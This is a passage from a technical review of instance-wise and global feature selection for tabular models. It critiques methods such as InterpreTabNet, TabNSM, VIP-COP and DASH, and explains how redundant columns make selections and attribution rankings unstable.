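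The most practical use of a count is to find possible shortcuts. A shortcut is a column that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that won't hold elsewhere, such as the scanner ID when a hospital reserves one scanner for its sickest patients. If a selector picks the scanner ID for 70% of patients, someone should test whether changing the ID changes the model's predictions. But a low count doesn't rule out a column as a shortcut, as the 0% for c in the three-column table shows.

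### What a count leaves out

How often a feature is selected doesn't measure the size of its effect. Suppose a past bankruptcy raises the predicted risk of default by 40 percentage points, but only 2% of applicants have one. If the selector picks that column only for those applicants, its frequency is 2%. Another column might shift every prediction by only three points, yet be selected for most applicants because the selector has room for one more feature. Frequency doesn't measure the direction of an effect either, since the selector picks income whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

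Selection counts also don't show how features interact. A selector can pick both columns in every row whether the model computes X1 + X2 or X1·X2, even though raising X1 always raises the sum but raises the product only when X2 is positive and lowers it when X2 is negative. Counting how often pairs of columns are selected together shows a little more. For the selector that always includes c, a and b each appear with c but never with each other, which suggests that c switches between them. Pair counts still can't distinguish the sum from the product, because X1 and X2 appear together in every row in both cases.

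Nor does a count reveal the order or kind of computation. One program for the three-column rule could check c and then read either a or b. Another could compute

0.1 + 0.8 × (c·a + (1 − c)·b)

without checking anything. Both give the same probability for every row, so a selector trained on their outputs can't tell them apart. A claim such as "the model first looks at c" therefore needs evidence from inside the model.

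### InterpreTabNet: stories about masks

TabNet produces its masks as part of its own computation, one at each successive decision step, so they can look like a train of thought. *InterpreTabNet* (Si, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to turn such masks into written explanations.

InterpreTabNet changes how TabNet learns its masks by drawing them from a Gumbel-softmax distribution and adding a reward to the training objective, weighted by r_M, for making the masks of different steps differ. The researchers retrained the model with different values of r_M and kept the most accurate model whose masks gave two or three columns at least 20% to 25% of the weight each. The chosen r_M was 9 for a table of census incomes and at least a trillion for a table of mushrooms. On the mushrooms, accuracy fell from 99.94% with the original TabNet to 96.62%. So when different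 steps highlight different columns, the training objective is at least partly responsible, and a reader can't assume that the problem naturally divides into those steps.

The prompt for GPT-4 contained a short description of the dataset and the names of the most prominent columns in each mask. For the census table, these were:

- Mask 0: work class, marital status and relationship
- Mask 1: work class and marital status
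- Mask 2: race, capital gain and hours worked per week
- Mask 3: work class, relationship and capital gain

The prompt didn't include any values, weights or predictions, so if GPT-4 writes that a column raises income, or explains why it matters, that must come from its prior knowledge of incomes. Si and colleagues partly intend this, and their early description of the output as "detailed hypotheses" seems right. Their later argument that GPT-4 shows a "genuine understanding of the data" is much harder to accept.

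The prompt also contained two sample stories for GPT-4 to imitate, and both contain errors. One, about predicting forest types, describes soil type 34 as "appearing in every step", although the list for the last mask contains only elevation and soil type 29. The other, about classifying poker hands, concludes that the third card has a "pivotal role in determining poker hand categories". But the order of the cards doesn't matter in poker, so the third card can't be more important than the fourth. Because a pair can be anywhere in the hand, InterpreTabNet couldn't have classified 99.5% of hands correctly without using the ranks of all five cards, so the prominent columns were only some of the ones it relied on.

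To check the stories, Si and colleagues varied the format and level of detail of the prompt. With their original prompt, GPT-4 drew deeper meanings from the columns instead of just sorting them into categories, so the depth of a story depends partly on the prompt. When they asked GPT-4 to answer as different experts, the interpretations stayed much the same, as one would expect if it draws on the same background knowledge each time. Giving it a false list of columns would have been a better test, because an equally convincing story would have shown that a convincing story is no evidence about the model. They also asked 20 graduate students, who had no way of knowing which story was true, whether the one based on InterpreTabNet's masks or the one based on TabNet's was more "relevant and reasonable". Twelve chose InterpreTabNet's, but a result at least that favourable would occur about a quarter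 of the time if all 20 had chosen at random.

The masks better support a comparison of men and women in the census table. Occupation and capital gains were prominent for men, and marital status was prominent for women. Si and colleagues present this difference as evidence that the masks are robust, but an unstable method would also produce different masks for two groups. They suggest that marital status matters for women partly because couples share household income. The masks provide no evidence for this explanation, which is also odd because the label is whether the individual's own income exceeds $50,000.

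The masks have better support than the stories, which are guesses that someone would still have to test. InterpreTabNet did better than existing methods on four of Yoon's six synthetic datasets, where the relevant columns are known. So the masks are reasonable evidence of which columns had high weights at each step.

### TabNSM: a heatmap that isn't a selection

Eslamian and Cheng (2026) describe TabNSM, a neural network for predicting numbers from wide tables. It had the lowest error on seven of their nine benchmarks. They argue that only a few columns matter in each row and that TabNSM finds them with sparse attention, which limits the columns that exchange information. For each column, TabNSM combines information from neighbouring columns, from coarse summaries of blocks of columns, and from the few blocks that score highest for that row.

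Eslamian and Cheng show a heatmap, with one line per row of the table and one cell per column, as evidence that TabNSM adapts to each row. Some columns are bright in almost every row, which they read as a sign that those columns are globally influential. Others are bright only in certain rows, which they read as confirmation that TabNSM activates different subsets of columns for different rows.

The heatmap's cells are attribution scores, so they don't show which blocks the attention mechanism selected. The scores are calculated from the network's internal representation of each column and from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. An ordinary linear regression can produce the same kind of heatmap. If each column's score is its coefficient times its value, the scores vary from row to row with the values, even though the model applies the same formula to every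 row.

Another problem is that Eslamian and Cheng rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each row. In their task of predicting the driving range of electric vehicles, the top column could shift the prediction by 100 miles for one car and by one mile for another, and both cells would be equally bright. A column that is bright in most rows therefore ranks highly in those rows, but its effect on the predictions could still be small.

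TabNSM also lacks LSPIN's closed gates. A separate mixing pathway and several direct connections carry every column forward, including those in blocks the attention mechanism didn't select. When Eslamian and Cheng removed the mixing pathway, the typical error on the electric-vehicle table rose from 1.199 to 570.09. Plain linear regression had an error of 35.2 on the same table, so the reduced network probably failed to train properly. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much information the pathway normally carries, but it does show that the pathway is more than a minor addition to the sparse attention.

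Eslamian and Cheng also trained TabNSM with 20 random seeds and found that its prediction error was stable. They didn't report whether the heatmap was stable too, and two networks can predict equally well from different columns. The heatmap therefore supports only the claim that one trained network's output is sensitive to different columns in different rows. To show that the sparse attention is responsible, they could have recorded which blocks it selected for each row and counted the selections.

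### VIP-COP: one ranking of crime statistics

*VIP-COP* (Chen, Ding and Akoglu, 2026) is further from instance-wise selection because it produces a single ranking for the whole table. It chooses which training rows and columns to give a tabular foundation model as context. It repeatedly draws subsets of columns, runs the model with each one and records how well the model predicts validation rows. A linear regression then estimates how much each column contributes to that performance. Columns with higher estimates are more likely to be drawn in the next round.

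To show that the ranking is interpretable, they ran VIP-COP for 100 rounds with the foundation model TabICLv2 on a table of crime statistics for 1,994 US communities. They first removed 22 of the table's 122 columns and turned the violent crime rate into a high-or-low label. The top four columns were the share of children living with two parents, the shares of Black and white residents, and the share of children born outside marriage. These are also the four columns most strongly correlated with the crime rate. Nine of the ten most correlated columns were in VIP-COP's top 20, whereas two would be expected by chance.

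The agreement is far too close to be luck, so VIP-COP does find columns that predict the label. But a simple correlation finds the same columns without running any model, so the result shows little about how TabICLv2 uses them. The ranking also can't show why a column predicts crime. A community's racial composition is correlated with poverty, policing and many other factors, and a column can rank highly because of any of them.

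Chen and colleagues also interpret the differences between the two rankings. Four columns measure the share of two-parent households in slightly different ways, and all have similar correlations with the crime rate, between 0.66 and 0.74. However, their VIP-COP scores fall steeply, from 0.0089 to 0.0039, 0.0027 and 0.0006. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that VIP-COP detects redundancy, because each further version adds less than the one before.

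That explanation fits a method that adds columns one at a time, but VIP-COP's scores are meant to approximate Shapley values. Interchangeable columns have equal Shapley values, so redundancy alone would give the four versions similar scores. The steep fall could reflect real differences between the columns, or it could come from the sampling, since a column whose early estimate happens to be high appears in more of the later subsets. Comparing the scores with correlations doesn't settle this, because Chen and colleagues count agreement as confirmation and disagreement as extra insight.

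The case study used a single random seed, which the researchers name as a limitation. Repeating the analysis with other seeds would show whether the same version of the two-parent column always comes first. Without those runs, the results support roughly grouping columns into more and less predictive ones, but not ranking similar columns within a group.

### Counting over resampled data

Some methods build repetition into the selection and report how often each feature is selected. *Select-then-Knock* (Nir and Keinan, 2026) does this to find biomarkers, which are measurements, such as a gene's activity, that could guide diagnosis or treatment. Its method, STK, randomly divides the rows of the table into two parts. It uses one part to choose a short list of candidate columns and the other to compare each candidate with a knockoff, an artificial column that imitates the candidate's correlations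 but has no connection of its own with the outcome. Candidates that clearly beat their knockoffs pass. STK repeats this process for 25 random divisions and keeps the columns that pass in at least 13.

Each division of the data produces one list of selected columns for the whole table. A frequency of 50% therefore means that the column was selected in half of the divisions, and doesn't show whether it matters for half of the patients. As with the frequencies over rows, these add up to the average number of columns selected, in this case per division. A gene that matters for one patient in ten could have a frequency of 10% over rows and 100% over divisions, if each part of the data contains enough such patients.

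Repetition is good at removing accidental selections. In 30 simulated datasets where no column was connected to the outcome, an average of 6.7% of the divisions selected at least one column, but STK's final list was empty every time. This is because a column must pass in a majority of the divisions, or at least 13 of 25. If the divisions are treated as independent draws, a column that passes each one with probability 0.3 has less than a 2% chance of reaching that majority. The majority rule also removes real signals that are hard to detect. With 20 true columns, the average division found 18.7% of them, but the final list contained only 15.0%.

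For a column that passes with probability 0.7, the same calculation gives a 98% chance of reaching the final list, whether the column is a real signal or a persistent mistake. Nir and Keinan imagine an extreme case in which a selector always returns the same false column, together with one of 25 true columns chosen at random. Over many repeats, the false column is selected 100% of the time and each true column about 4% of the time.

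An analyst can combine the two kinds of count by retraining an instance-wise selector on resampled data, calculating each column's frequency over the rows each time, and reporting how much those frequencies vary. This estimates the variance between training runs, which the usual standard error omits. It can't correct a mistake that every run repeats. For example, if an encoding selector leaves out c every time, c's frequency is 0% with no variation.

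## Why do redundant features make selections unstable?

Retrained selectors can disagree even when all of their selections are correct. A selector is trained to find a smallest sufficient subset of features, and many rows have several. This can happen because different columns carry the same information, or because the model's rule allows more than one justification for the same output. The training objective gives all of these subsets the same score, so the one the selector returns depends on chance.

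### Copies in the data, alternatives in the function

Redundant features are columns that carry the same or nearly the same information about the prediction. A bank might record income per month and per year, and a hospital might describe a tumour by its radius, perimeter and area.

In standard feature selection terms, a column is strongly relevant if removing it makes the best possible prediction worse. It is weakly relevant if removing it does not, but it still adds information to some subset of the other columns. Monthly income may be strongly relevant in a table with no other record of income. Adding yearly income makes both columns only weakly relevant, even though the applicants and their chances of default have not changed.

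Global selection often aims to find a Markov boundary, a set of columns with none that could be dropped, such that the label is independent of all other columns given the columns in the set. The boundary is unique if every combination of values can occur. Redundant columns rule out some combinations, so the boundary may not be unique. The bank's table has at least two, one with monthly income and one with yearly income.

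*Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) lists three causes of unstable selection: too few rows, highly similar columns, and equivalent sets of columns. Equivalent sets are harder to spot than duplicate columns. For example, income and debt together carry the same information as income and the debt-to-income ratio, even though debt and the ratio may not be very similar. Finding every equivalent set can be computationally intractable.

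A row can also have several smallest sufficient subsets when all the columns are independent. For example, the bank's rule is y = x1 OR x2, and the applicant with both a bankruptcy and arrears is the row (1, 1), where either column is enough. At (0, 0) both columns are needed, and in each of the other two rows only the column that equals 1 is needed. If the four rows are equally common, an ideal selector could select x1 in 50% to 75% of rows, depending on how often it picks x1 at (1, 1).

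The number of alternatives can be large. Suppose a model accepts anyone who passes at least five of ten independent tests. For someone who passed all ten, any five passes are enough, so this row has 252 smallest sufficient subsets.

More data helps if the instability comes from having too few rows, but it doesn't determine which of two exact copies to select, or whether to select x1 or x2 at (1, 1). A table of correlations would reveal the copies but would show nothing unusual about x1 and x2, which are both strongly relevant.

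### A copied column in the three-column table

In the three-column table, the label usually follows a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. If we add a fourth column, a′, that exactly copies a, then the pairs {a, c} and {a′, c} are both sufficient in a row with c = 1. Both give an average log loss of 0.33 and contain the same number of columns, so the objectives of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X don't favor either one.

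The selector's starting weights and the random draws during training determine which of two copies it selects. Joint training probably magnifies a small initial preference. If the selector selects copy a more often, the predictor trains more on a, which makes a the better choice in the next round. Selecting both copies would avoid the arbitrary choice, but under INVASE the extra copy adds a penalty of λ and doesn't improve the prediction.

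Suppose the selector always returns {b, c} when c = 0. These are some of the possible selection frequencies:

| Selection when c = 1 | a | a′ | a or a′ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always {a, c} | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| always {a′, c} | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| {a, c} or {a′, c}, equally often | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The frequency of a can be anything from 0% to 50%, while the frequency of "a or a′" is always 50%. In the last line, a and b differ only in that b has no copy, yet a reader would think that b matters twice as much.

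The same thing happens when analysts count selections over resampled data. Stability selection runs a selector on many random subsamples and keeps the columns whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) quotes the observation that highly correlated variables "split the vote". If two copies of a column are each selected in half of the subsamples and the threshold is 60%, the method drops both. In a simulation in that paper, several columns were noisy measurements of one hidden variable. Any one of them would have been more useful for prediction than any column outside the group, but they were selected less often than many weak predictors. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which stability selection found few stable columns and predicted poorly as a result.

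Redundant columns in real data are more often near-copies than exact copies. Suppose a′ differs from a in a random 2% of rows. Then a is the slightly better predictor, because it matches the label in 90% of the rows with c = 1 and a′ matches in only 88.4%, but a selector needs enough rows to detect the difference.

Only the rows where a and a′ differ can distinguish them, and there the label agrees with a 90% of the time. Over n rows with c = 1, the expected lead of a over a′ in correct matches is

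0.02 × (0.9 − 0.1) × n = 0.016n

The standard deviation of the lead is about 0.14√n. The expected lead reaches two standard deviations at n ≈ 310, which takes a table of about 620 rows because c = 1 in half of them. The choice depends on only about six of those 310 rows, the ones where a and a′ differ. In a table of 100 rows, there is a 37% chance that a and a′ are identical in every row with c = 1.

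If the copy differs in a share d of rows, about 6.25/d rows with c = 1 are needed, so a copy that differs in 0.2% of rows takes about 3,100. Choosing the wrong copy also raises the loss only slightly. With a 2% difference, the average log loss in the rows with c = 1 rises from 0.325 to 0.359, and an imperfectly trained network could easily have an error larger than this increase.

### No selector can tell which copy a model reads

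With an exact copy, no amount of data is enough. Consider two models of the four-column table:

- Model 1 outputs 0.1 + 0.8 × (c·a + (1 − c)·b)
- Model 2 outputs 0.1 + 0.8 × (c·a′ + (1 − c)·b)

Model 1 never uses a′, and Model 2 never uses a. Because a equals a′ in every row that occurs, the two models give the same output for every such row, so the joint distribution of rows and outputs is the same for both.

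A selector trained on that distribution depends only on a sample of rows with their outputs and a random seed, so the same sample and seed produce the same selector for both models. The probability q, over samples and seeds, that the selector names a as the column being read is therefore also the same for both. The selector is right about Model 1 with probability q and about Model 2 with probability at most 1 − q. So for any sample size, if the selector is right about one model more than half the time, it is wrong about the other more than half the time.

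This limit applies to L2X, REAL-X and any other method that learns only from real rows and the model's outputs on them, however accurate its networks are. Finding out which column the model uses requires running it on rows where a and a′ differ, for example after changing a and leaving a′ as it was.

If the copy isn't exact, the real rows may include some that separate the models. If a and a′ differ in 2% of rows, the models' outputs differ only where c = 1 and a ≠ a′, which is 1% of rows. In those rows one model outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, so one such row is enough in principle to tell them apart, and a sample of 300 rows has a 95% chance of containing one. Recorded outcomes would require 620 rows because, unlike a model's probabilities, they contain random noise. A selector would still have to learn the difference from that one row among 300.

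The limit doesn't apply in the same way to models with built-in selection such as LSPIN, whose open gates show which copy's value entered the predictor. But the gate for a could open in one training run and the gate for a′ in another. The selections from the two runs would then differ, even though each correctly identifies the value its own predictor received.

### Measuring agreement between runs

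Analysts can measure how unstable a selector is by comparing the subsets it picks in different runs. The simplest measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, which is the number of columns in both subsets divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each pick four columns and share two, their Jaccard index is 2/6, or about 0.33.

A drawback of this index is that long lists overlap by chance. Bommert and Rahnenführer describe a measure that corrects for this. For subsets A and B of a table with p columns, it is

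(|A ∩ B| − e) / (√(|A|·|B|) − e), with e = |A|·|B|/p

where e is the expected overlap if both subsets were random. The score is 1 for identical subsets and averages 0 for random ones. With forty columns, the two runs that share two of their four columns score (2 − 0.4)/(4 − 0.4), or 0.44. For more than two runs, the analyst averages the score over all pairs.

Neither measure recognises copies. Bommert and Rahnenführer therefore propose treating two columns as exchangeable if their similarity exceeds a threshold, such as a correlation of 0.9. Their measure pairs up the columns that appear in only one of the two subsets, uses each column at most once, and adds the number of pairs to the overlap. It then corrects the total for chance, using random subsets of the same table. An older measure instead adds the correlations between similar columns to the Jaccard index. The measures disagree completely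 about {a, c} and {a′, c} in the four-column table:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.33 |
| Jaccard index with correlations added | 0.67 |
| Overlap corrected for chance | 0.00 |
| Overlap corrected for chance, copies exchangeable | 1.00 |

The score is 0 because two random pairs from four columns share one column on average, and these two pairs also share one. Yet the two selections carry the same information about the label, so the score of 1 is right for someone who cares about that information. It would mislead an auditor who wants to know which column the model uses.

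One-to-one pairing also keeps near-copies from inflating the score. Suppose one run selects five near-copies of income and another selects a single, different near-copy. An earlier measure that counts every column with a similar partner gives these runs a perfect score, although one list is five times as long as the other. Pairing each column at most once gives only one match.

*Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) notes that researchers have proposed at least 16 measures of stability, and recommends one by Nogueira as the only one with all five properties it considers desirable. Nogueira's score is 1 minus the ratio of two variances. The numerator is the variance of each column's selection across runs, averaged over the columns. The denominator is the variance expected if each run picked the same number of columns at random.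 Suppose that, in a row with c = 1, half of many runs return {a, c} and half return {a′, c}. The columns a and a′ each have a variance of 0.25 and the other two have none, so the average is 0.125. Random pairs would give 0.25, so the score is 0.5, which suggests only moderate stability even though every run selects the same information.

All of these measures compare whole subsets and don't describe individual rows unless the analyst computes them row by row. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) suggest a simple measure for a single row, which is to repeat the explanation many times and report the share of runs that return exactly the same set of top columns. This also works for retrained selectors. In the four-column table, the share might be 50% for a row with c = 1 and 100% for a row with c =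 0, a difference that an average over all rows would hide.

Conti and colleagues convert this share into a "weight of evidence" by comparing it with the probability of the set under random guessing, which makes the result harder to interpret. They put that probability at 1/4 for a set of two columns. A pair that comes up in half of the runs therefore has a weight of log 3, or 1.1, which counts as support for the pair even though the other half of the runs returned a different result.

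Their analysis does show why redundancy is so damaging to a list of top columns. Two columns keep their order with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

σ₁² + σ₂² ≤ ε(μ₁ − μ₂)²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores of the columns over the runs, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances. If the averages differ by 0.1 and each standard deviation is 0.02, the order holds in at least 92% of runs. If the two columns have equal averages, as copies often do, the right-hand side is zero, and the condition fails however small the noise is.

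### How stable are selections in practice?

The explanation method can also make selections unstable, even when the model and the row are fixed. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test in which LIME explained the same row 100 times, using a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each time, LIME generated 1,000 altered copies of the row and selected five columns. Only three columns appeared consistently. The selections varied because LIME generated the copies at random, so generating more of them should help.

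Retraining the model is another source of instability. *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) compared the importance scores of neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The scores from different networks were uncorrelated on both datasets and for every importance measure tested. The instability was worse for columns with weak effects and for columns highly correlated with others.

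The third source of instability is the data. To test its effect, Schäfer and colleagues' benchmark, SelectArena, used 25 bootstrap samples of each dataset, with rows drawn at random with replacement, and compared the selected columns using Nogueira's score. They treat a score below 0.40 as poor and above 0.75 as excellent. Most methods were stable when the table had many rows per column and much less stable when it had few.

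The most accurate selectors were not generally the most stable. The F-test and methods based on distances between rows were the most stable, followed by methods based on information theory. Selection by a single decision tree or a random forest led to better predictions than the F-test but was less stable. Methods that search through subsets by adding or removing columns were barely more stable than random selection. This is partly because the benchmark filled in random columns when a method did not finish within the one-hour limit, and one of these methods ran out of time in up to 47% of its runs.

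The F-test is probably stable because it scores each column separately, by how strongly the column is associated with the label. Near-copies get nearly equal scores, so they tend to be selected together. A tree that has split on one copy gains little from splitting on the other, so it tends to use only one. The F-test doesn't account for redundancy, but it doesn't account for interactions either. In the three-column table, c alone carries no information about the label, so the F-test would score it close to zero and wrongly leave it out in nearly every sample.

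Removing redundant features can also cause problems. Schäfer and colleagues added columns of noise to each table and measured how many of the selected columns were real. A method that looks for a Markov boundary did worse than random selection. They suggest that it discards redundant columns, which are common in real data. The benchmark requires a fixed number of columns, so the method may then have to fill the remaining places with noise.

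Research on genes found the same pattern much earlier. *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability* (2011) compared methods of choosing genes to predict disease. The t-test, which also scores each column separately, was the most accurate method and the only accurate one that was clearly more stable than random selection. The elastic net, designed to keep groups of correlated genes together, was not significantly more stable than the lasso, and neither was stability selection. Two other methods were more stable than random selection but less accurate, so stability alone does not show that a selection is good.

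These benchmarks concern global selection. An instance-wise selector has the same difficulties, and it can also choose a different copy of a redundant feature in every row.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Redundant columns also limit what any ranking can say about a family of retrained models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study global importance scores, such as the average absolute SHAP value φ_j(f) of column j in model f. They define three properties of a ranking:

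- It is faithful to a model f if it puts column j above column k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one column above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Under the theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if the models have what the paper calls the Rashomon property. This means that for any two columns j and k in a correlated group, some model scores j higher and another scores k higher.

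Suppose a ranking of two such columns has all three properties. Because it is complete, it places one column, say j, above the other, k. Because it is stable, it also places j above k for the model that gives k the higher score. But faithfulness to that model requires k to be above j, which is a contradiction.

The argument is correct and very short, because it follows almost directly from the Rashomon property. A single list can't agree with two models that disagree with each other. Any one of the properties can be given up, and Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the scores of many models and reports ties.

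The theorem differs from the limit on telling copies apart. If a bank uses one fixed model that reads a and not a′, a ranking with a on top is faithful, stable and complete, because it has to match only that model. The difficulty is finding out which column the model reads. The theorem becomes relevant when the bank retrains the model and the new one reads a′.

Whether the Rashomon property holds depends on the columns. If swapping columns j and k would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training procedure treats all columns alike, then each is equally likely to rank above the other, apart from ties. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it does. In the paper's test on Lending Club loans, three pairs of columns had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, but none was unstable, because one column in each pair was clearly more important.

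The same thing happens with the breast cancer data. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models and measured the flip rate, which is how often two features swap order in importance when the model is retrained. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their flip rate was 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but quite different importance, had a flip rate of 2%. Some of the flipping came from splitting the data differently for each model. When the researchers used the same split for every model, the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 of 435 to 102.

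For neural networks on the same data, 87% of pairs had flip rates above 10%. To see how much of this came from SHAP's random sampling, the researchers ran SHAP 20 times on one network. Only 11% of pairs then had flip rates above 10%, so most of the instability came from the networks.

### How lopsided does boosting make the scores?

Caraker and colleagues also derive a formula for how much one column of a correlated pair dominates the other in gradient-boosted trees. If the correlation is ρ, the ratio of their scores is 1/(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The derivation uses three axioms:

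1. A column's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it.
2. Any column in the correlated group can be the one that the first tree splits on first.
3. With T trees, that first column gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits, and each of the others gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²).

The idea behind the third axiom is that once the model has used the first column, only the part of the other column that the first can't predict is still useful, and that part has a variance of 1 − ρ². Dividing the two numbers of splits gives the formula, so it is only as good as the axiom. The measured ratios on artificial data were very different:

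| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.96 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.42 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.62 |

Caraker and colleagues add a correction factor that fits trees with one split well, and they describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. Even that description overstates its accuracy for deeper trees, where the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. They attribute the depth-3 result to each tree having room for several columns, so that later splits use the columns the first split did not use. The impossibility theorem does not depend on any of these axioms.

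### How common are flips?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, using different random seeds, and checked every pair of columns with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which column ranked higher. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among tables with fewer than 20 columns and 93% among wider ones.

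The survey counts a table as unstable if even one pair of columns swaps places in the ranking, including two minor columns near the bottom. The 68% therefore isn't the share of datasets in which the most important column changes, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. Wide tables have many more pairs, so part of the rise from 35% to 93% follows from this definition.

The figure also isn't clearly a lower bound, although the researchers argue that it is. With 20 models, a pair exceeds the threshold if at least three models are in the minority. A pair whose true minority share is 10% does so only 32% of the time, so the survey misses many borderline pairs. (The paper also gives 60%, but that is the rate for a true share of 15%.) But a pair with a true share of only 5% still exceeds the threshold 7.5% of the time, and if a table had 30 such pairs, all independent, at least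 one would exceed it 90% of the time. The two errors work in opposite directions, and the survey doesn't show which is larger.

### From global rankings to single rows

The theorem and the survey concern global rankings across retrained models, but the proof also applies to single rows. If two models order j and k differently for a given row, no fixed ranking without ties can be faithful to both models for that row. A similar argument applies to selections. If one model uses only a and another uses only a′, a method that must return exactly one of the two can't be stable and also correct for both models.

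Caraker and colleagues also argue that explanations of single rows are, on average, at least as unstable as global rankings, because averaging over rows reduces the noise in a column's score and leaves the gap between two columns unchanged. Averaging does reduce the noise if the models' randomness is independent of the rows, but it can also shrink the gap. In the original three-column table, where a and b are uncorrelated, a's SHAP value is 0.30 in size and b's is 0.10 in every row with c = 1. The values are reversed in the rows with c = 0, so both columns have a global average of 0.20. Small differences between retrained models could then flip the global order of a and b every time, even though the models all agree about the order in every row.

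The argument does hold when a′ is an exact copy of a. Neither feature has an advantage in any row, so the gap is zero in each row as well as on average.

The paper's most direct evidence about single rows comes from a simulated lender. The researchers generated 10,000 loan applications with five income columns, such as salary and bonus, that had a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and three unrelated columns. They trained 25 models and identified the main reason for each model's decision on each of 6,602 rejected applicants. For 43.2% of these applicants, the main reason depended on the model. Salary and bonus swapped most often, for 10.8% of the applicants. The 43.2% appears to include applicants for whom only one of the 25 models had a different main reason, so the chance that a single retraining would change a given applicant's reason is probably well below 43%.

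## What can be reported when several features carry the same information?

If a lender's main reason for refusing an applicant switches between salary and bonus each time it retrains its model, naming one of them as the reason is misleading. The alternatives all give something up:

| What to report | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar columns | A stable answer for each row | Which column in the group matters |
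| An average over retrained models | A stable score for every column | A description of the deployed model |
| Several sufficient subsets | The alternatives for each row | Brevity |
| A range over all good models | Whether a good model can do without a column | Single rows, and most kinds of model |
| Shapley values | A share of the credit for each column | A single answer, since the shares depend on how absent columns are filled in |
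| MinShap | The columns that no others can replace | Every column that has an exact copy |

### Grouping columns first

The simplest option is to treat near-copies as one feature. In the four-column table, where a′ is a copy of a, a selector could use one mask entry for the pair {a, a′}, showing or hiding both columns together. In a row with c = 1, it would then return the pair and c for any random seed. This result wouldn't show whether the model reads a or a′, but selecting the columns separately wouldn't show that either.

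Sunny (2025), in *TangledFeatures*, automates the grouping for global selection:

1. Link any two columns whose correlation, ignoring its sign, is at least τ. All columns connected by a chain of links form a group.
2. Train many random forests, giving each one a randomly chosen column from every group plus all the ungrouped columns. Keep the column with the highest average importance in each group.
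3. Rank the remaining columns by importance, and keep the top ones until they account for 99% of the total.

Sunny tested this on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, predicting two angles in its backbone from the distances between its atoms. Many of these distances change together. For the first angle, the importance rankings were almost identical across ten bootstrap samples, while those from the elastic net and another common selector varied a lot. Some of this stability comes from step 2, which removes each column's closest substitutes before the rankings are compared.

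The loss of accuracy depended on the predictor. For the second angle, a random forest explained 80% of the variation with all the distances and 81% with only the selected ones, but linear regression fell from 71% to 61%. XGBoost fell from 80% to 60%, although the 60% may be a copying error because it is so close to the linear model's 61%. Sunny describes the overall loss of accuracy as slight, which understates the loss for the linear model.

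The choice of τ can change the groups completely, and Sunny reports neither the value used nor the results for other values. Suppose a bank records an account's balance in eight successive months, and neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.9. If each balance depends only on the previous one, the first and last months have a correlation of 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Setting τ to 0.85 puts all eight months in one group, even though the first and last are only moderately correlated, while setting it to 0.95 leaves eight separate features. Requiring every pair in a group to exceed the threshold would prevent such chains, but someone would then have to decide where to split them.

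Grouping by correlation also ignores how the model uses the columns. Suppose this month's debt and last month's debt have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, and the model uses only the difference between them, because rising debt predicts default. Each month's debt has a correlation of only 0.22, in absolute value, with that difference, so using one month to represent the group loses most of what the model uses.

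### Averaging over retrained models

DASH keeps the columns separate and averages their SHAP values over many models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe the full procedure:

1. Train 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the columns, so it often has to use one copy because the other is unavailable.
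2. Discard the models that predict clearly worse than the best one.
3. From the rest, pick up to 30 models that differ as much as possible in the columns they use.
4. Compute SHAP values for the same rows with each model, and average them cell by cell.

The result is an average contribution for every column in every row. The spread across models shows which contributions depend on the model.

The researchers measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 repetitions. They compared DASH with the best of 30 tuned models, and with a plain average over models that differed only in their random seeds:

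| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging, and step 3 adds little. On the breast cancer data, picking models at random from those that passed step 2 gave a stability of 0.919. On the superconductors, taking the most accurate models gave 0.976, better than DASH. Training one very large model doesn't help. On the simulated data, a single model with about 15,000 trees was the least stable of all, at 0.938.

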